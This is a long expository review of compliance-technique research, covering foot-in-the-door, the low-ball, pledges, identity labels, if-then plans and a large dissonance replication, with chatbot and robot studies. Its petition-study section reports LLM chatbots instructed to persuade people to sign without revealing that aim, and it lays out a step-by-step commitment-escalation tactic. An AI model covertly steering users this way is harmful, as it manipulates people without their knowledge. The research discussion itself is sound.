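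The feeling of having done one's share is a serious obstacle when the same person immediately asks for more. Friends who have just helped you move a sofa may feel entitled to refuse if you ask them to move the piano too, whereas a neighbour's request a week later is considered afresh. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts foot-in-the-door with a related danger in online activism called "slacktivism", in which a token act such as liking a post replaces further help instead of leading to it.

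Burger's account fits the mixed results, but with six or so processes to choose from, it could be made to fit almost any outcome. Its predictions about which arrangements should work are more useful. Compliance should rise most when people actually carry out the first request, when it takes more than trivial effort, and when the second request continues the first. A chatbot that asks twice in one conversation is the same requester with no delay, which risks weakening the effect. It can reduce that risk by extending its first request, as when a few survey questions lead to a longer survey.

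### How the effect has held up

*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) pooled 120 experimental groups. On average the technique worked, but nearly half the groups showed no effect or a reversed one. Some reversals would occur by chance if the true effect and the samples were both small. They would also occur if Burger is right that the technique backfires under some conditions, and we can't tell which explanation is correct just by counting reversals.

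Later meta-analyses found an average effect of roughly r = .1 to .2. If about a third of people comply overall, that is a gain of 9 to 19 percentage points, compared with 31 in the inventory experiment and 59 in the best lawn-sign group. These averages come from published studies, so they are probably too high. The meta-analyses also found that the time between requests and the size of the first request made little difference, and that the technique could work whether one person made both requests or two people made one each. Together, these findings fit none of the theories especially well.

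The technique has failed with some target requests. In three experiments on recruiting blood donors, a small first request increased neither the number of people who said they would give blood nor the number who did, though other blood-donation studies have found an effect. Giving blood may frighten people enough that a slight change in how they see themselves doesn't matter, and the same might be true of other high-stakes requests.

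*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) provides the best evidence on the original experiments. It reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine, run in 2003 and again in 2013.

| Country | 2003 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Effective | No significant effect |
| Poland | Not effective | No significant effect |

The technique worked in one of four tests. Compliance also dropped over the decade. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the one Freedman and Fraser reported.

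They explain the results by the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its closeness to everyday situations. This may mean that a call about household products was a novelty in 1966, while by 2013 people had heard many such calls and knew what tended to follow. Another possibility is that fewer people will now let strangers into their homes at all, which limits how much any technique can help. The pattern does not prove that Poles and Ukrainians differed in 2003, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the true effects are alike. But it does mean that the original procedure can't be relied on to work today, even when a human makes the call.

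When the requester is human, we can expect foot-in-the-door to raise compliance slightly on average, often by too little for a single study to detect, and sometimes to lower it. A 40-point gain from a chatbot would need explaining as much as a failure would.

### A bank chatbot asks for a rating

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) ran the main test with a chatbot, reported in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*. They recruited Germans through Facebook groups and offered a raffle of three €20 vouchers. Participants knew they were talking to a machine, and typed questions to a banking chatbot to find out whether they could use their debit card in the United States. The chatbot ran on IBM's Watson Assistant, which interprets what a user types and selects a suitable reply, unlike today's chatbots, which compose their own.

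After answering the question, the chatbot made its target request, asking the user to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire to give feedback on the service. In half of the conversations, it first made a small request, asking the user to rate the chat with one to five stars, and went on to the questionnaire as soon as they had done so. On Burger's account, this arrangement suits a single requester because the second request continues the first.

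Adam and colleagues also varied how human the chatbot's wording was. Unlike the plain version, the more human one said hello and goodbye, called itself Alex, used "I", asked users how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before, and responded to their answers with some sympathy.

| | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 63% | 77% | +14 pp |
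| Human-like wording | 84% | 95% | +11 pp |

The small request raised compliance in both versions, and the human-like wording raised it more. The paper says that people who received the small request were "more than twice as likely" to agree, but that comes from an odds ratio of 2.5. Odds are the number of yeses divided by the number of noes, and they change much faster than percentages when most people say yes. If agreement rises from 63% to 77%, people are about 1.2 times as likely to agree.

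That increase is only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the published coefficient and its standard error, runs from 1.0 (no effect) to about 6.2.

Adam and colleagues expected the technique to work better on people who felt more "social presence", the sense of dealing with someone warm and personal. They reasoned that people want to look consistent to others as well as to themselves. They found no significant effect of social presence on how well the technique worked, and concluded that it works through people's wish to be consistent in their own eyes. This fits the self-perception explanation but supports it only weakly. The analysis included 153 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate interaction. Also, 84% of people already agreed to the human-like chatbot's request when no smaller request came first, which left little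 room for the technique to increase agreement.

### The 22 people who refused to give a rating

The largest problem is that the analysis left out about half of the 308 people who started, including those who refused the small request. Of the 308, 32 did not finish and 97 failed at least one check on whether they had noticed features of the chat, such as being asked for feedback twice. Adam and colleagues removed another 22 who declined the small request, which was to give a star rating, because the hypothesis was about people who had granted it. They cited Snyder and Cunningham as precedent. They also removed four people who found the scenario unrealistic, which left 153.

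All 22 refusers came from the groups that got the small request. The other groups must have included people who would have refused to give a rating, but nobody could identify and remove them because the chatbot never asked them for one. The study therefore compared people who had agreed to the small request with a mix of people who would and wouldn't have agreed.

A rough calculation shows that leaving out the 22 people who refused the small request could reverse the result. If the 179 people who finished and passed the checks were split evenly, about 90 got the small request. Without the 22 refusers, 68 remain, and about 86% of them, or 58 people, agreed to the questionnaire, compared with about 74% in the groups without the small request. If all 22 would have turned down the questionnaire too, the rate falls to 58 out of 90, or 64%, and the technique lost the bank some feedback. It breaks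 even if about 8 of the 22 would have said yes. In earlier foot-in-the-door research, people who refused the small request nearly always refused the large one too.

So the experiment's results could reflect a real effect, no effect, or a chatbot that put some people off by asking twice. Freedman and Fraser's lawn-sign result avoids this problem because they included people who refused the first request. A company deciding whether to use the technique should include them too, since it wants to know how many of all its customers will fill in the questionnaire, including those annoyed by the request for a star rating.

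Complying also took little effort, because the conversation ended once people clicked "yes" or "no" and nobody had to fill in the chatbot's questionnaire. They were already taking part in a study and may have expected more questions, which would help explain why 63% agreed to the plainest version of the request.

The experiment has a proper bare-request control, because the same chatbot made the same target request with and without the small one, but it has no human comparison. Adam and colleagues say they did not show chatbots to be more or less persuasive than people. The nearest human equivalents come from other settings. The phone experiment by Cialdini, Trost and Newsom, which also led from a few questions to a long questionnaire, produced a gain of about 5 percentage points. Guéguen and colleagues (2013) had a woman ask men in the street to take home a survey of 45 questions. Agreement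 was 30% among men who heard only that request and 60% among those who had first answered eight quick questions, to which the answer was mostly no. The chatbot's gain of 11 to 14 points falls between those in the two human studies, but that range is wide enough to include almost any positive result.

### Robots

Several teams have tried the technique with robots. Lee and Liang (2019) reported in *Robotic Foot-in-the-Door* that it could also work for a robot. Boos, Schauer and colleagues (2024) returned to Adam and colleagues' question about human-likeness in *(Un-)persuasive robots*, using three experiments to test whether a robot's human-like cues change the foot-in-the-door effect. Unlike a chatbot, a robot has a body and shares a room with the person, so these studies are only weak evidence about chatbots.

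*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* compared many ways for a robot to get a person to move out of its way when their goals conflicted. With foot-in-the-door, 46% of participants complied. That was about average for the friendly strategies and well above the 26% for a robot that thanked people in a domineering way, as if they had already agreed. Almost every strategy, including foot-in-the-door, did better than using no strategy, which was roughly a bare request. The study did not test a human making the same requests.

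The answers in that study seem to describe what people thought they would do. Nine participants, for instance, said they would switch the robot off when it used a negative strategy. People are bad at predicting such reactions. When a psychologist asked students to imagine a stranger lightly touching their arm while asking them to sign a petition, the students were sure the touch would make them refuse, but in field experiments it makes people more likely to sign.

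Much of the other research on robots examines which features make a robot more persuasive. Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022) reviewed 54 papers on this question in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*. Comparing robots with and without a feature helps designers choose between them, but it does not show whether a sequence of requests works better than a single request, or whether the sequence would work equally well for a human persuader.

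### The missing test with a language model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing foot-in-the-door with a bare request when the persuader is a chatbot built on a large language model. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026), which proposes a model of how agents built on generative AI persuade people, cites the robot experiments by Boos and colleagues.

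The result is hard to predict. A language model can choose a first request that suits the person, link it naturally to the second, and wait for a good moment, none of which a scripted bank chatbot could do. It can also thank people convincingly, which would help if Crano and Sivacek are right about rewards. But people who use chatbots every day already get requests for ratings and feedback from all kinds of software. They may grant small requests by reflex, without concluding anything about themselves, or they may see the larger request coming, as people in Poland and Ukraine perhaps did with telephone requests.

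Such a study would need to be much larger than the one by Adam and colleagues, whose four groups averaged 38 people. Researchers would need about 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 63% to 77%. If the true effect is an r of .1, at the low end of the pooled estimates, they would need about 390 per group. They would have to count everyone who received the small request, including people who didn't agree to it, and preferably check whether people did what they agreed to.

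Freedman and Fraser's use of two different requesters also suggests a way to test the explanation. Researchers could have a chatbot get the small favour from some people and a human get it from others, then have a second human make the target request to everyone. If people comply because of what they concluded from their own behaviour, the chatbot's small request should increase compliance as much as the human's does. If it increases compliance less, then favours done for a machine have less effect on how people see themselves, and a chatbot would lose part of the effect even with an ideal script.

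## Promises and step-by-step commitment in conversation

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small favour. A persuader can also start by getting people to say what they will do, or what sort of person they are, and rely on them to live up to it. Car dealers do this with the low-ball technique, and campaigners with pledges. Psychologists have also tried describing people as voters instead of asking them to vote, and having people plan when and where they will act. These techniques require only a conversation, so a chatbot can attempt them as easily as a person can.

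### The low-ball

A car dealer and a customer agree on a price. The dealer then claims to have discovered that the owner would lose money on the sale and that the car really costs $500 more. If this technique, called the low-ball, works, the customer is more likely to pay the higher price than someone who heard it at the start.

Robert Cialdini and three colleagues published the first experiments on the technique in 1978. In one, they phoned psychology students and invited them to take part in a study. They told some students at the outset that it began at seven in the morning, and told the others only after they had agreed to come. Seven of the 29 students in the first group turned up (24%), compared with 18 of the 34 in the second (53%).

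*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 comparisons, from English-language journals, between low-ball requests and requests that gave the full terms at the outset. After a low-ball, 53.7% of people complied, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms first (r = .21). The odds ratio was 2.41, but people were only about 1.6 times as likely to comply after a low-ball.

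Burger and Caputo pooled the participants from all the studies, which can mislead when studies differ in size and in how readily people comply. Here it makes little difference, because averaging the gains from the 19 studies gives 22 percentage points, almost the same as the pooled gap of 21. Publication bias is a bigger worry, since the search covered only published articles and a typical study had about 30 people per group. But the two largest studies, with more than 130 people per group, found gains of 23 and 18 points, so lucky results in small samples are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

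The technique seems to fail when the cost rises too far. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. When they asked for the full amount at once, 26.3% gave it. When they first got agreement to a smaller sum, the result depended on how small it was:

| First amount requested | Gave $2 in the end |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | 10.8% |

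Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these percentages are rough. But across five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half, compliance was 27.6% after a low-ball and 35.5% without one. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that low-balling helps. People may suspect a trick when the price jumps, or the first figure may make the second look expensive.

Burger and Caputo describe three processes that could make the low-ball work:

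- Commitment to the action: people have decided to do something, and they stick to the decision when the cost changes.
- Commitment to the requester: people feel that they have promised this person their help and still owe it.
- Self-presentation: people worry that backing out will make them look insincere, cheap or lazy.

Burger and Petty (1981) found that the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms. This is easier to explain if people feel they owe something to the person they said yes to than if they are only sticking to a decision. Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some people before they could answer the first request. These people agreed to the worse terms less often than people who had said yes aloud, which is what we would expect if people comply to protect their image. But saying yes aloud may also strengthen a commitment to the action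 or the requester, so Burger and Caputo conclude that all three processes probably contribute.

The result with two requesters suggests that the low-ball may work less well for a chatbot. Foot-in-the-door worked in Freedman and Fraser's lawn-sign experiment even though a different person made the second request, but the low-ball seems to depend more on who is asking. A customer who has accepted a chatbot's price may feel no obligation to it and little embarrassment about backing out. The 19 comparisons date from 1978 to 2014, before chatbots could bargain convincingly, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect would remain.

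### Pledges

With a pledge, the persuader asks people to promise something, without hiding what it involves, and hopes they will keep their word. People who sign pledges are often already keener than people who don't, so comparing the two groups shows little about the effect of promising.

Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, got round this by randomising what campaigners asked for. In 2016, organisers from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, approached people on university campuses before the Pennsylvania primary and the general election in Colorado. They asked people to sign a pledge to vote during some shifts and a card requesting an election reminder during others. Both groups then got a reminder by post, but the one sent to pledgers mentioned their pledge.

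In Colorado, voting records showed that 65.0% of the pledgers voted, compared with 60.8% of the comparison group. In Pennsylvania, where many people had missed the deadline to register, turnout among those who could still vote was 39.1% for pledgers and 34.6% for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Combining the two states, Costa and colleagues estimated that the pledge raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 6.4). The gain was 5.6 points among people with no record of voting before. The pledge had no clear effect on previous voters in either state.

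The increase of 3.7 points is much smaller than the low-ball's 21, but the comparison group had also talked to an organiser, signed a card and received a reminder. The estimate therefore comes close to isolating the effect of making the promise and being reminded of it.

Just asking people whether they expect to vote seems to do less. Costa and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a question had no effect on turnout and another in which it had a weak effect. They also show how people can escape a commitment by denying they made it. Among teenagers who had pledged to abstain from sex and then had sex, 82% denied ever having pledged.

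Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, describe the evidence on environmental commitments as mixed. Wording may explain some of the variation. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Most of them first took one of 21 differently worded honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group could identify the most effective oaths.

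People took the honesty oaths on a website, without a requester in front of them whose good opinion they might lose, so a commitment evidently does not require a face-to-face witness. This suggests that promises could also work in conversations with chatbots. But participants knew that researchers would see what they did, so it doesn't prove that people would keep a promise made only to a machine.

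### Identity labels

People who think of voting as part of who they are may be more likely to vote. In 2011, Christopher Bryan and colleagues tested whether a small change in wording could produce this effect. Just before an election, they gave people one of two versions of a ten-question online survey. One version asked how important it was to them "to be a voter" in the election, and the other asked how important it was "to vote". They reasoned that the noun offered people an identity they could claim by voting.

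Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who answered the noun version. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) point out in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* that this is an enormous effect for a voting campaign. A single non-partisan letter raises turnout by about half a point, and the best phone calls from volunteers raise it by about three points.

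Gerber and colleagues repeated the comparison by phone before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee, with about twenty times as many people as the larger of the original field experiments. The noun "voter" had no detectable advantage, and a shorter standard message encouraging people to vote appeared to work better than either version. Bryan and two of his co-authors replied that the effect should appear only in competitive elections that attract wide attention, because in other elections being a voter is not an identity worth claiming.

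Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) answered this objection in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*. They preregistered a test for the 2016 presidential election and asked the questions online the day before the vote, as in one of the original experiments.

| Election | Turnout after "be a voter" | Turnout after "vote" | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California (original) | 95.5% | 81.8% | 88 |
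| 2009 governor, New Jersey (original) | 89.9% | 79.0% | 214 |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 30.1% | 31.1% | 4,468 |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 75.9% | 78.5% | 1,678 |

In 2016, another group answered questions about shopping, and 77.8% of them voted, so neither version clearly increased turnout. Even in the three most competitive states, the noun and verb groups voted at almost the same rate (81.7% and 81.0%).

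Bryan (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argues that people who run replications also make choices that can skew the result, and that a failed replication helps a career more than a successful one. This warning is fair in general, but it applies less to the 2016 test because Gerber and colleagues fixed the design and analysis in advance. The large effect of the noun is very probably not real. These experiments leave open whether a persuader can influence people by labeling them more fully, such as by telling them over several minutes that they are someone who acts on their values.

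### If-then plans

People often fail to do things they mean to do. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties the action to a particular moment, as in "If I have finished breakfast on Tuesday, then I will walk to the polling station." The arrival of that moment should bring the action to mind, so the person doesn't have to remember it or decide again.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of d = .65. If half of people overall reached their goal, that would mean about 65% of those with a plan succeeded, compared with 35% of those without one. This estimate is probably too high because it comes from the older literature. A more recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, covered 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found a small-to-medium effect.

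Plans help most when people already want to reach the goal, so a persuader can use them to turn agreement into action, but they are less suited to winning agreement. In a voting experiment that Costa and colleagues describe, Nickerson and Rogers found that turnout rose more when callers asked people what time they would vote and where they would be coming from than when callers only asked whether they would vote.

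Of the four approaches, asking people to make a plan should depend least on who is asking. A plan works through a cue that the person meets later, when the requester may no longer be there, so a chatbot that asks about someone's plan for Tuesday morning should help about as much as a neighbour who asks the same question.

### The petition experiments

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested pledges, identity labels and if-then plans with chatbots built on large language models. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team ran two preregistered studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

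The procedure was much the same each time:

1. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it. Each study used eight petitions, on causes such as preventing nuclear war, ending the suffering of mother pigs and letting asylum seekers work.
2. They had a text conversation with an AI model, which lasted about seven minutes on average. In most groups the researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign, without revealing that this was its aim.
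3. They rated their support again.
4. They received an invitation to sign. Anyone who was willing had to enter their name and email address in a form, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

About a fifth of participants were in a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, and then received the same invitation. This rules out the possibility that any friendly chat with an AI makes people more willing to sign things. The outcome measure is also better than the one in the bank chatbot experiment, where people only had to say they would fill in a questionnaire.

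In Study 1, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave 4.9 points more of their bonus payment to the organisation, and they were 11.3 points more likely to let it keep money they had raised when they could switch to another charity. A tedious task, in which each click earned the organisation 3p, produced weaker evidence. Persuaded participants made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

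Study 2 compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each strategy group and 2,000 in the control group. It used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and results were broadly similar across the four. On average, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 points.

| Strategy | What the instructions told the model to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven strategies | +23.7 pp |
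| If-then plans | Help the person plan when, where and how they will act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Draw out increasingly specific commitments | +20.6 pp |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Identity labels | Build up the person's view of themselves as someone who acts on their values | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
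| Information about impact | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

Under the commitment-escalation instructions, the model led the person from values they shared, to things they intended to do, to an explicit pledge, so that signing would seem like the only consistent response. With the petition to protect trees, for example, a model might first ask whether the person values the woods near their home, then whether they would be willing to speak up for them, and finally whether they will promise to sign today. This draws on Freedman and Fraser's work, but the person makes a statement at each step instead of doing a favour.

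### How much the ladder of promises adds

People who went through commitment escalation were 20.6 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked about something neutral. But they had also spent several minutes hearing about the cause from a fluent, attentive AI that was trying to get their signature, so the difference combines the effect of a persuasive conversation with any additional effect of the step-by-step promises.

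Isolating the effect of the promises would require a group whose AI tried to persuade them without using any particular technique. Study 2 had no such group, but the other strategies provide a rough comparison. Commitment escalation produced 4.4 points more than the weakest strategy, which was giving information about the issue, and only about 1 point more than the average of the other seven. With 1,000 people per group, chance could create a gap of up to about 4 points between two equally good strategies. If an AI with no strategy would have done at least as well as the weakest of the eight, the best estimate is that the promises added no more than 4 or 5 points.

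That assumption could be wrong, because a lecture full of facts might get fewer signatures than a simple appeal. We can't resolve this by comparing commitment escalation with the randomly chosen persuasion prompts in Study 1, because the two studies differed in other ways. Those prompts raised signing by about 13 points, which looks much weaker than commitment escalation, but some of the difference must come from the models, the petitions or the participants, since instructions to give information about the issue raised signing by 12 points in Study 1 and 16 in Study 2.

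The strategies may also have overlapped. Every model had instructions to get a signature, and one that was supposed to appeal to emotion could still have asked for a promise. This would shrink the differences between groups and make commitment escalation look less useful than it is. To check whether the models had followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how strongly they had experienced each intended psychological effect. Each strategy generally scored highest on the effect it was meant to produce. But participants answered after deciding whether to sign, and someone who has just signed a petition may well report feeling committed whatever strategy the model had used.

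The success of if-then plans is puzzling because people were invited to sign straight after the conversation and had almost no time to forget. The planning may have worked through commitment instead, since asking someone how they will sign assumes that they will, and by answering they more or less agree to do it. If so, comparing the two strategies understates the effect of commitment.

A gain of a few points would match the best human evidence. When campaign organisers asked for a pledge instead of a signature on a reminder card, turnout rose by 3.7 points. The two figures come from different countries and measure different actions. The petition studies also had no human persuaders, although a contest between AI and professional fundraisers did. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the technique transfers from humans to chatbots, but it does suggest that a chatbot is unlikely to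 gain 20 points by extracting promises. A direct test would add a group that has an equally long persuasive conversation in which the AI never asks for a commitment. If about 40% of that group signed, detecting a 4-point gain from the promises would take around 2,400 people in each of the two groups.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The conversations also changed opinions, but those that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In Study 1, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly chosen prompts, but the two kinds of conversation had almost the same effect on signing. In Study 2, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

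Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conditions with larger effects on attitudes had larger effects on signing. The correlation was .05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in Study 1, and .18 across the eight strategies in Study 2. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few conditions, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the eight strategies runs from about −.6 to .8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign.

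Participants' reports of how much they learned are clearer evidence that the effects on attitudes and signing have different causes. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of .87 in Study 1 and .85 in Study 2, while the correlations for signing were weakly negative (−.15 and −.16).

The two effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it (those scoring above 5 on a seven-point scale). This analysis was exploratory, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked that supporters' attitudes hadn't stayed the same merely because their ratings had no room to rise. The supporters complied without needing to be persuaded, a result the researchers compare to the distinction in politics between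 mobilising people and persuading them.

This would explain why facts did so little to increase signing. Someone who already wants to end the suffering of mother pigs needs a reason to fill in the form today, not more evidence about pig farming. A sceptic may move from opposing the petition to feeling neutral about it, a large change in attitude that produces no signature. The pledge experiments also had their largest effect on students who had never voted, while those who already voted had less room to change.

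Signing a petition takes a minute, and these participants were paid to take part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle outside a survey will be getting people to talk to the AI at all. A campaign's own members are the most likely to do that, and based on these results, they are also the people whose behaviour a chatbot can change most.

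## Arguing for a view and coming to hold it

A persuader can supply arguments or get the other person to come up with them, as debate coaches do when they assign a student the unpopular side. For decades psychologists attributed any change of opinion that followed to cognitive dissonance, and tested this explanation by asking people to write essays against their own views. In a very large 2024 repeat of that experiment, people's opinions changed, but the condition that was supposed to cause the change made no difference. The result bears on AI because writing assistants now suggest arguments to people as they write.

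### The essay experiment

Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. The thoughts "I am against this" and "I have just argued for it" conflict, which feels unpleasant. The essay is already written, so the easiest way to feel better is to decide that higher fees might not be so bad.

If the student was paid well or given no choice, they can attribute the essay to the money or the order, so their opinion need not change. The theory therefore surprisingly predicts that opinions should change more when there is less outside pressure to write.

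Researchers test this prediction with an experiment called induced compliance. They ask people to write arguments for a position they oppose, reminding some that they are free to refuse and simply telling the others to start. Everyone then rates the position, and those who felt free should have moved further towards it. The earliest versions varied the payment instead of the choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports that induced compliance became the dominant way of studying the theory.

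In a typical experiment, Croyle and Cooper (1983) measured students' opinions one to three weeks in advance and invited only those who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten students wrote in favour of the ban after hearing that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour of it on instruction, and ten wrote against it. The students who chose to argue for the ban changed their minds far more than the others (d = 2.40, 95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.37). Taken literally, this effect size means the average student in that group moved further than about 99% of the others.

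That estimate is unreliable because the groups were as small as those in the experiment on politeness to computers. Two meta-analyses of induced compliance found smaller average effects, d = 0.81 in 2011 and d = 0.51 in 2014, but they pooled studies with similarly small groups. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and found that they averaged about 17 people per condition and that none was preregistered. If the true effect were 0.51, a comparison of two groups of 17 would detect it only about three times in ten.

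### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on Croyle and Cooper's experiment, partly because it measured opinions before and after the essay, but they improved the design. Their study was a Registered Report with 4,898 students in 39 labs, 19 countries and 14 languages.

In nearly every lab, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase, already had enough arguments against it, and wanted arguments in favour. Each student then had to call over the experimenter, who told those in the low-choice group to begin. In the free-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a consent form to sign. Students then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

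A third group, also given a free choice, wrote about other topics that future committees should look into. This neutral essay makes a better baseline than the one Croyle and Cooper used, because their third group argued for what they already believed, which can strengthen a belief. The experimenters didn't know which essay each free-choice student had been asked to write, so they couldn't nudge the two free-choice groups in different directions.

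After exclusions, mostly of students who were about to leave the university or had guessed the study's purpose, 3,822 remained. Of these, 2,724 had also rated the fee increase in a survey at least a week earlier.

| Average rating | Essay for the increase, free choice | Essay for the increase, low choice | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
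| Support for the increase afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer (d = 0.77) but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two groups that argued for the increase differed by d = −0.03 in support afterwards (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) and by d = 0.02 in change since the survey (−0.07 to 0.11). Vaidis and colleagues had based their plans on a cautious estimate of 0.20, and both intervals exclude an effect that large.

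Students who argued for the increase by choice ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, with d = 0.26 for support afterwards (0.18 to 0.34) and d = 0.31 for change (0.22 to 0.41). They still firmly opposed it, at 2.60 on a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree". Their support had risen by one point, but it also rose by about half a point among students who wrote the neutral essay, perhaps because they too had read that a committee was taking the idea seriously. Arguing for the increase therefore accounts for only about half of the one-point change.

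Earlier researchers often dropped people who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side, sometimes a fifth of a group. This skews the comparison, as leaving out the bank customers who wouldn't give a star rating does. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in their main analysis. When they repeated the analysis without those students, choice still made no significant difference and the essay still had an effect.

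### The dispute over dissonance

Defenders of the theory have a reasonable objection to the choice result. In a commentary, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, higher than in most earlier studies. If these students felt free enough to experience dissonance, then both groups experienced it, and we would expect both to change their minds. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms make all participants feel freer than participants did in the 1980s. They reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the fee increase, those who felt freer had changed their minds more.

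Sleegers and colleagues, who had worked on the replication, replied that people in the low-choice groups of nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet researchers had still counted those results as support for the theory. Dissonance theorists also disagree about whether dissonance sets in above a threshold of freedom or simply increases with freedom. The second version doesn't fit the data well, because a two-point difference in felt freedom made no difference to opinions. The result of the reanalysis may also have arisen because students who strongly opposed the increase both resented the task and refused to change their minds.

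Critics also blamed the pandemic, nervous experimenters, essays that were too long, and the short unrelated task that students did first. On the last point, Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect that an unrelated task can abolish would rarely occur in everyday life.

Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann discussed what to conclude when a classic finding fails to replicate. According to Sleegers and colleagues' summary of their commentary, the usual defences of such findings have little evidence behind them. If an effect depended heavily on local conditions, it should appear at some sites and not at others, but failed replications tend to fail in much the same way everywhere. Distinguished researchers are also no better than others at reproducing effects. The fee experiment fits this pattern, because its results did not vary significantly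 between labs, and some of the labs had found dissonance effects in the past.

Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance, and the theory could be right even if one experimental method fails. The threshold argument is the only objection that explains the data well. But if a mild instruction from a stranger in a laboratory leaves people feeling free enough for dissonance, the hundreds of participants in earlier low-choice groups should often have changed their minds too.

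That leaves the effect of the essay itself, which has at least three possible explanations:

- Dissonance comes from the inconsistency alone, whether or not people chose it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers commented that this result "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.
- Students inferred their opinion from what they had written, as self-perception theory predicts.
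- Students persuaded themselves. They had to think of reasons for higher fees, and some of the reasons seemed good.

Students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. However, discomfort can accompany a change of mind without causing it. If it were the cause, the students who felt most conflicted should have ended up more favourable to the increase, but they ended up less favourable. When the researchers adjusted for how conflicted students felt, the gap between the essay groups grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points instead of shrinking. These analyses were exploratory, and students who already hated the idea probably felt worst while writing, which would hide some of dissonance's effect. Still, the simplest reading is that the arguments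 changed students' minds and the discomfort was a side effect.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

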